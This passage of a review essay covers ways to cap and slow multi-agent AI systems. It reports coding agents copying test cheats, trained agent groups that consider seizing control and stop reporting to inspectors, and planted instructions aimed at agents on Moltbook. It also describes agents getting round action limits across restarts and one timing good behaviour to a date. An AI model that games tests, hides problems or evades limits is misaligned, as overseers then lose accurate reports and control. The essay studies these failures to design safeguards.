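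A later experiment avoided this by controlling what the record showed. When the record included one accepted cheat, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents sometimes cheated even when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Of the 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 not told this.

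Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. This action-level control worked almost perfectly, but the rejected code still served as an example. Removing it from the record might help, though Vaid leaves that for future research.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

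These results don't show cheating spreading from one agent to a whole network. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11% to cheat can't have copied it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest colleagues fail, since six failing teammates raised cheating from 0% to 14% in another experiment. The later increase looks more like copying. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

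Restarting an agent between tasks is an easy precaution that seems to remove most of what it picked up from its teammates. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

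### Groups in training and in public

Developers have begun to train agents in groups, which could create an incentive to amplify. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Training rewards every member for the group's result. Such groups perform better as they grow. Zarov and colleagues worry that this could give more capable systems a reason to seize resources, and that long-term objectives could make a group hard to shut down.

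The tests were mostly reassuring. In 300 runs of a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none did, although about nine in ten considered it. None joined a simulated cyberattack. A fishing game comes closest to testing the worry about resources. Agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed, but the rules stated what the sustainable quota was.

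Reporting to people became less common, however. In the takeover scenario, every run early in training included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards no more than 7% did. Reports of the cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they didn't test this. An operator of such a group couldn't count on its members to report one that had exceeded a limit.

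Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is probably the largest gathering of agents outside the laboratory to date. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts drifted away from their stated personas. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually disengaged before a quarrel escalated.

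Other evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents had little influence on each other. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and concluded that the social layer "largely fails to emerge". Almost 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts an analysis in which 93% of posts received no response, but argues that such a platform's design can cause harm even when no individual model breaks a rule.

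Some posts are meant to make other agents act. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt action, and that those posts drew more warnings from other agents. Their measure counts everyday words such as "use" and "should", so most of those posts were probably harmless. They also couldn't see whether any agent followed a post's instructions.

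Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents and judged structural risks, meaning harms from large-scale deployment of agents, to be "mostly theoretical" so far. The study didn't test this judgement, since a count of tools couldn't detect such harms. Its data end in February 2026, five months before OpenAI agents under evaluation acted together to break into another company's systems. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, also rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, so the potential for harm is growing. Stein's judgement still seems fair for harm to whole markets, because the best field evidence, from German petrol stations, concerns older pricing software rather than agents built on language models.

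### Ceilings on a whole collection

Limits on individual agents fail when an agent can create others that inherit its permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to address this. A public register would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software would check the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms before they went ahead.

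Under AULA, the responsible person decides in advance whether an agent may copy itself, how many copies it may make, how many generations may follow, where they may run, and how much each may spend. An unregistered copy would break the policy, and revoking an agent would also revoke every sub-agent below it.

The limits on number and generations have to work together. If every agent may create ten others, one agent becomes a group of 11 after one generation, 111 after two and 1,111 after three. A ceiling on the whole group avoids this problem, since a group limited to 1,000 emails can send no more than that, whatever its size. Blycha and colleagues include such ceilings because a limit on a single copy doesn't account for what the copies do together.

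A collection also has a limit on how often it can ask its responsible person for a decision. Without this limit, more copies would mean more requests, and approval fatigue already sets in with a single agent. If a collection exceeds its allowance, the software narrows what it may do or stops it from making copies until the person has caught up. An agent can't approve a request from its own copy.

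Nobody has tested AULA, but simpler ceilings already work. The software around Zarov and colleagues' model stops the chief executive from hiring more specialists than its budget allows. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such ceilings, arguing that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. If that is right, a ceiling below the threshold could prevent runaway growth rather than just slow it.

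### Limits on rate, spending and communication

Many ceilings fail because whoever sets them can't see or control the whole group of agents. Reid and colleagues organise their framework around this problem, sorting deployments by who governs the agents.

| Setting | Who can limit the total | In the marketing example |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | The retailer caps its own agent's emails |
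| Several organisations share a platform | The platform, under agreed rules | An online marketplace caps messages from all its sellers |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No single party | Separate shops email the same customer |

The framework also divides failures between agents into four types. Agents may misunderstand each other. Errors or malicious instructions may spread from one agent to the next. Agents with competing interests may collude or exhaust a shared resource. Finally, many agents may react to the same signal at once and destabilise the system they all depend on. The framework lists possible controls for each type and who could apply them, but it makes no policy recommendations.

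Controls on a single agent or group include hard limits on action rate, total spending and tool use. A shared platform can also delay transactions, or use circuit breakers that first slow agents down and then pause them. For example, if thousands of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, they could drive up its price and then all switch again. A delay gives people time to step in, but it could also prolong the swings by making agents act on old prices.

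Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource, because an organisation that holds its agents back loses out to those that don't. A customer's attention is one such resource. A shop that sends one email a week may just leave more room for its competitors' emails.

An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) suggests that a cap's effect depends partly on whether agents can see it. Agents based on GPT-4.1 Mini, instructed to maximise everyone's welfare, requested shares of a common resource. The average overclaim ratio was 0.64 without a cap, 0.07 with a visible cap and 0.02 with a hidden one. A few agents seemed to treat the visible cap as a target. When their real need was low, 16 of 256 requests matched the cap exactly, compared with 2 of 256 when it was hidden.

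Charging more as the resource became congested led to the most efficient use, with an overclaim ratio of 0.04. These comparisons were made after the fact for one small model, but they fit Reid and colleagues' advice to keep the trigger points of circuit breakers secret. Secrecy is practical for a platform, but firms can hardly comply with a law whose limits are secret.

Limits on communication are meant to reduce imitation and the spread of errors. An operator can restrict agents to monitored channels, shorten the history they share or rephrase messages to remove hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file named after the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four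 of them spent four days looking for it while people told them it wasn't real.

But agents also use these channels to correct each other. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where those agents stayed silent. A limit that blocked cheats and warnings equally might therefore achieve little. Warnings also worked better before a cheat was accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the automatic check had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and sending warnings before that point.

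### Smaller, specialised agents

A system can also consist of agents that are each too limited to do much alone. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose combining specialists whose abilities, information, tools and budgets are deliberately restricted. No single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted web pages and also communicate freely with the outside world. The agent that coordinates the others needs limits too, or it becomes the powerful general system the design was meant to avoid.

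The retailer could have one agent write emails, another choose the recipients and a third control the budget. If the writing agent began to exaggerate, it couldn't send its emails to more people. But if the retailer scored all three on sales, the agent choosing recipients would have its own reason to send the exaggerated emails widely. Spera's proof also shows that agents that are safe separately can reach a forbidden result together.

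Hyland and colleagues accept that their approach yields less general ability for the same computing power. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes letting regulators cap the agency of AI systems, much as they set emission standards. Regulators would first need an agreed measure of agency, whereas they can already measure exhaust gases with instruments.

### Trading halts and addictive feeds

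Financial markets already limit speed without judging each trade. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes the crash partly to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms and puts the cost at about $1 trillion. Under the rules at the time, a 10% fall halted the whole market only before 2:30 p.m., and prices reached their low at about 2:45.

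Regulators then introduced short pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with price bands. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall can stop it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The bands block a trade only because the price has moved too far too quickly, and the same trade may be acceptable an hour later. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which is another version of the problem with visible caps.

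Laws on addictive feeds limit who is shown a post and how often. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict feeds that use data about a child to choose or rank posts, unless a parent consents. They also restrict notifications at night. The posts remain legal, and a child can still search for them or follow the accounts that publish them. The industry group NetChoice challenged the California law on free-speech grounds, so a rule can raise questions about censorship even if it leaves every post online.

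Both kinds of rule depend on someone who can see the total. An exchange records every trade, and a social network controls its own feed. Trading halts also respond to a sudden change in one number, so pressure on shoppers that builds up over several years would never trigger one.

### A cap on marketing emails

Suppose a customer is on the mailing lists of 20 shops, and each shop's agent emails her once a day, so she receives 140 marketing emails a week. A regulator could limit each sender to two emails per customer per week, or limit the total each customer receives to 20 per week. The table shows how many emails she gets under each rule, including when more shops add her to their lists or when each shop splits into three brands.

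| Rule | 20 shops | 40 shops | 20 shops with three brands each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 140 | 280 | 420 |
| Two a week from each sender | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Twenty a week for each customer | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only the cap on how many marketing emails the customer receives limits the total. Her email provider could enforce it, because all the messages pass through its system. The provider would have to recognise and count marketing emails, but it would not have to decide whether they were truthful.

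Someone still has to choose which 20 emails arrive. Suppose 14 of the original 140 exaggerate a shortage. If the provider picks at random, about two of the 20 will be misleading. If it auctions the places and misleading emails earn the most, the shops that send them can outbid the others, and all 14 may get through. The cap would then have removed only honest emails, just as a quantilizer can end up choosing only misleading ones. Giving each sender an equal share would reward shops for splitting into more brands. Letting the customer choose which shops may use the places would solve both problems but give her more work.

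A cap can also make each email worse. An agent limited to two emails a week instead of seven needs more sales from each, so it has more reason to exaggerate. If 10% of its emails were misleading before the cap, the customer received an average of 0.7 misleading emails a week from that shop. At two emails a week, 35% would have to be misleading to do as much harm. The agent might also switch to text messages or app notifications, which the email provider can't count.

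### Evasion, lost benefits and counting

Operators can split their activity among many identities. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A limit on each account would hardly affect someone with 88 accounts. Linking every agent to a verified person or company would help, but identity checks are hard to do on that scale. They also wouldn't limit the combined activity of thousands of shops that really are independent, so the cap in the marketing example has to apply to the customer's inbox.

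Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Blycha and colleagues admit that AULA can't stop someone from copying such a model onto hardware outside the system. Instead, banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This should work fairly well against an agent that needs to make payments or bookings, but much less well against one that only needs to publish text.

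Caps can also block useful work. Zarov and colleagues' group of agents scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent. Much of the benefit came from doing more computation. Across their benchmarks, a single agent that produced as much text as the group achieved about four fifths of the group's improvement but took about three times as long. A limit on copies would therefore mainly slow down tasks like these.

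That may not be true of the largest projects. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a group of about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI didn't try it with a single agent, so nobody knows how many were necessary. A general cap of 100 copies would have ruled out that project along with a spam campaign of the same size, which is a good reason to set different caps for different uses.

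It isn't clear what counts as one agent. Estimates for Moltbook range from about 120,000 profiles in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data to the 2.8 million sign-ups that De Mooy reports. Vaid counts an agent again in every round, so 2,292 places in the networks became 9,167 agents. The chief executive and eight specialists in Zarov and colleagues' company run on one set of weights, so they could count as one agent or nine. *Ecology of AI Agents* counts active systems rather than machines, processes or requests to a model. That makes sense for studying population growth, but an operator could get around a cap on active systems by having one agent do ten agents' work, one task after another. A regulator could avoid much of the difficulty by capping emails, payments or trades, which email providers, banks and exchanges already record.

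## Limiting where, when and for how long agents run

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating advanced agents, however their developers built them, by the number of actions they take before a person has to step in. An inspector who can count emails or trades can also count these actions. The proposal is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes.

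The proposal starts from the list of actions that developers let an agent take. They can leave out anything plainly dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions, such as searching the web or calling a software tool, are each harmless in normal conditions, and a few of them together add little risk. But thousands or millions of actions chosen to serve one goal could gradually push the world into a state where the next ordinary action does serious harm.

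Short sequences of actions aren't always safe. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's example, the agent leaked customer data in three steps. Osogami's premise is more plausible for extinction, which an agent is unlikely to cause in so few steps.

Limits on training compute, the usual alternative, miss agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. The compute used for this reasoning is hard to measure because agents may share the work and reuse each other's stored results. Osogami also doubts that anyone could monitor the world for signs of an unknown catastrophe. Counting an agent's actions requires neither measuring compute nor monitoring the world in this way.

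### Extending the limit by experience

Under the simplest version of the rule, agents may take T actions in a row without human help once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The assumption is that one more action can't raise the risk by much. Osogami compares this to accepting a model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations because models trained with 10²⁴ have behaved well. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

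Collecting that evidence could take a long time. If n independent runs pass without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million such runs. Raising the limit one action at a time from 100 to 1,000 would take 900 rounds, or about 2.7 billion runs. Doubling the limit each time would take only four rounds, but a 200-action sequence resembles a 100-action sequence much less than a 101-action sequence does.

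Even millions of runs cover few of the possible sequences of actions. With ten kinds of action there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of length 50, and an agent searching for a better result may choose one that nobody has seen. Osogami also warns that an agent could behave well until a set date, in which case its earlier record would not show how it would behave afterwards.

Osogami leaves three practical questions open. One is which actions to count. Osogami suggests counting those with outside effects, such as calls to other software or contact with people, because it makes little sense to count every word an agent generates while reasoning. But developers would propose the definitions, and they have an interest in defining actions broadly so that fewer are counted. For example, an email campaign to 1,000 customers uses 1,000 actions if each email counts as one, but only one action if the whole campaign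 does.

When agents interact, Osogami would record their joint behaviour as a graph showing how one agent's actions lead to another's, and limit the size of the whole graph. A central controller could enforce this limit, and separate agents could report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance, as pricing agents can when they react to each other's prices.

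Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down when it reaches a limit built into its objective. A counter outside the agent seems safer, and Moon and Varshney have proved that one small agent framework enforces such a limit. However, stopping at a fixed count can do damage. For example, an agent updating a shop's shoe prices could stop after changing only half of them.

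### When restarting defeats the limit

Suppose an agent is limited to 50 outside actions per run and needs 120 to break into a company's network. If the operator erases the agent's files after every run and the target closes the connection, each run starts from nothing and the agent never succeeds. But if the agent can save notes or leave a hidden program on the target's computers, it can finish in three runs of 50, 50 and 20 actions.

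The marketing agent doesn't even need notes to continue after a restart. It can send 1,000 emails about low stock in 20 runs of 50, and customers will remember the earlier emails even though each restart erases the agent's memory. Similarly, a newly started pricing agent could read the market's past prices and continue where the previous one left off.

A regulator could prevent this by carrying the count over from one run to the next until a person reviews the work. Osogami would let an agent continue past its limit under careful human supervision. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, a limit of 50 actions would require 200 reviews a week and soon cause approval fatigue, while a limit of 500 would require only 20. Since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, reviewers would probably do better with a summary of the whole project than with the last 500 log entries.

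### Time, domain, user and stage of release

Other deployment limits don't require counting actions, and each has its own weakness.

| Limit | For the marketing agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | It runs only during the winter sale | A faster agent does more in the same period |
| Domain | It writes about shoes but never store credit | Harm can occur within the permitted domain |
| User | Only trained marketing staff may start it | Approved staff still want higher sales |
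| Stage of release | 50 shops try it before 5,000 do | Some harms appear only at full scale |

A time limit becomes less effective as agents speed up. In eight hours, an agent that acts once a minute takes 480 actions, while one that acts ten times a second takes 288,000. But if the only limit were on actions, such as 50 emails, an agent could spread them over a year, so preventing slow harms may require limiting both time and actions.

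Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and to more as evidence accumulates. It works well for catching rare faults that show up quickly. If one email in 10,000 contains a serious error, a single shop sending 1,000 emails has about a 10% chance of producing at least one, while 50 such shops together have about a 99% chance. But a trial in 50 shops can't show what happens when a customer gets similar emails from every shop she uses.

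A developer can also delay its own staff's use of a new model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each new version, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. Nobody could use that version for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days later. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems with memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to appear. Further training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

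### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar wait and two other restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but rejects a complete pause.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

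Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had found that its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models.

The third measure is an experimental waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

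The training delay postpones building a model and leaves existing models running, so it isn't a deployment limit. The release pause limits who may use a finished model, and the 14-day wait limits what Anthropic's own staff may use it for.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone them by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

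The figure comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, which forecasts when developers will reach the effective compute needed to automate coding. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to set the required level by extrapolating from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5.

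The forecasters assumed that the training delay would hold back the pretraining run but not the rest of research and development. Researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods with the models they already have, so the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have provided. For example, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, the company would lose about 2.5 days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

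A 14-day wait is forecast to have a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. The table also includes results from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same simulation to forecast artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Restriction | Milestone | Forecast delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
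| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

These forecasts all depend on one simulation, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even incremental improvements. The starting point is uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, based partly on an estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with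 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Häggström considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of models separate today's systems from a dangerous one, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days.

The forecast of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure the safety and security work that was Anthropic's main reason for the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If six weeks of their work stops someone stealing the next model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. It is less clear whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent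 these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Waits may also be easy to avoid. A California bill, SB 27, would require large developers to wait before using new models for AI research, starting in April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but warn that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve so fast that a new model below this threshold might outperform an older, larger one that had completed its wait. A developer could also benefit from research that a start-up did with the new model, because the wait wouldn't apply to the start-up.

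### What the EU AI Act restricts

The European Union's AI Act limits some uses of AI, but it sets no maximum number of actions or hours for an agent. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator can therefore act on a system's effect without discovering what goal the model learned.

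To fall under the ban, a system must have this effect and also use one of the listed techniques. Truthful emails about low stock probably don't qualify, and the Act's preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. It is less clear whether a tactic counts as "purposefully" manipulative if the marketing agent found it by testing headlines and nobody chose it. The preamble recognises harms that accumulate over time, but the ban applies to individual systems, not to the combined effect of thousands of independent shops.

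Some of the Act's other bans apply only in certain settings. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the same software can be legal elsewhere.

Osogami notes that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This presumption brings duties such as providing technical documentation. An agent built on a smaller model could run for months without reaching that threshold.

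### Who answers for an agent

Deployment limits also require someone to be accountable for breaches. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) approaches this through the economic theory of delegation and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

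Employers usually handle such gaps by rewarding good work, monitoring it and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will be enough for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing agents, along with visibility and inclusivity, and argues that all three need new technical and legal infrastructure.

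Under ordinary agency law, a principal is generally liable for what an agent does within the authority it was given. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so a person or company has to pay them. For the marketing agent, that could be the shop that set the goal, the supplier that built the agent or the developer that trained the model. A written deployment limit would make it easier to decide which. If the contract allowed the agent to run only during the winter sale, the shop would bear more of the blame if it ran the agent in March, and the supplier would bear more if the agent kept running because the supplier's timer failed.

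Amodei favours sharing responsibility according to fault. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI legislation. This approach suits harm with an identifiable cause. It works less well if 5,000 shops each contribute 0.02% of the pressure on customers, because no single shop is worth suing and each can show that its own campaign was reasonable.

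### Competitors, delayed benefits and slow harms

A developer that limits itself bears most of the burden alone. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to think the cost would be ruinous. However, one day's trading is weak evidence.

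A legal limit on all American developers would remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the limit would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but they could still catch up while the leaders waited. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

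Limits on release also don't address what a developer has already built or discovered. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that someone could steal an AI company's methods even if the company never released a dangerous model. Westover also compares blocking only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

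Delay also postpones benefits to the public. Amodei argues against stopping partly because of the benefits he expects in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and each month of waiting harms people who need a treatment sooner. That harm is easier to justify if the wait is long enough to reveal a problem.

Suppose complaints about a misleading email campaign take 60 days to arrive on average, with a constant chance of arriving each day. A 14-day trial would catch about 21% of them, and a 90-day trial about 78%. Customers complain only if they receive the emails, so a 90-day laboratory test would produce no complaints, and a small release is the better way to detect slow, reversible harms. If the harm is irreversible, like the catastrophes that concern Osogami, even a small release may be too dangerous, and the developer has to rely on tests that the agent might recognise.
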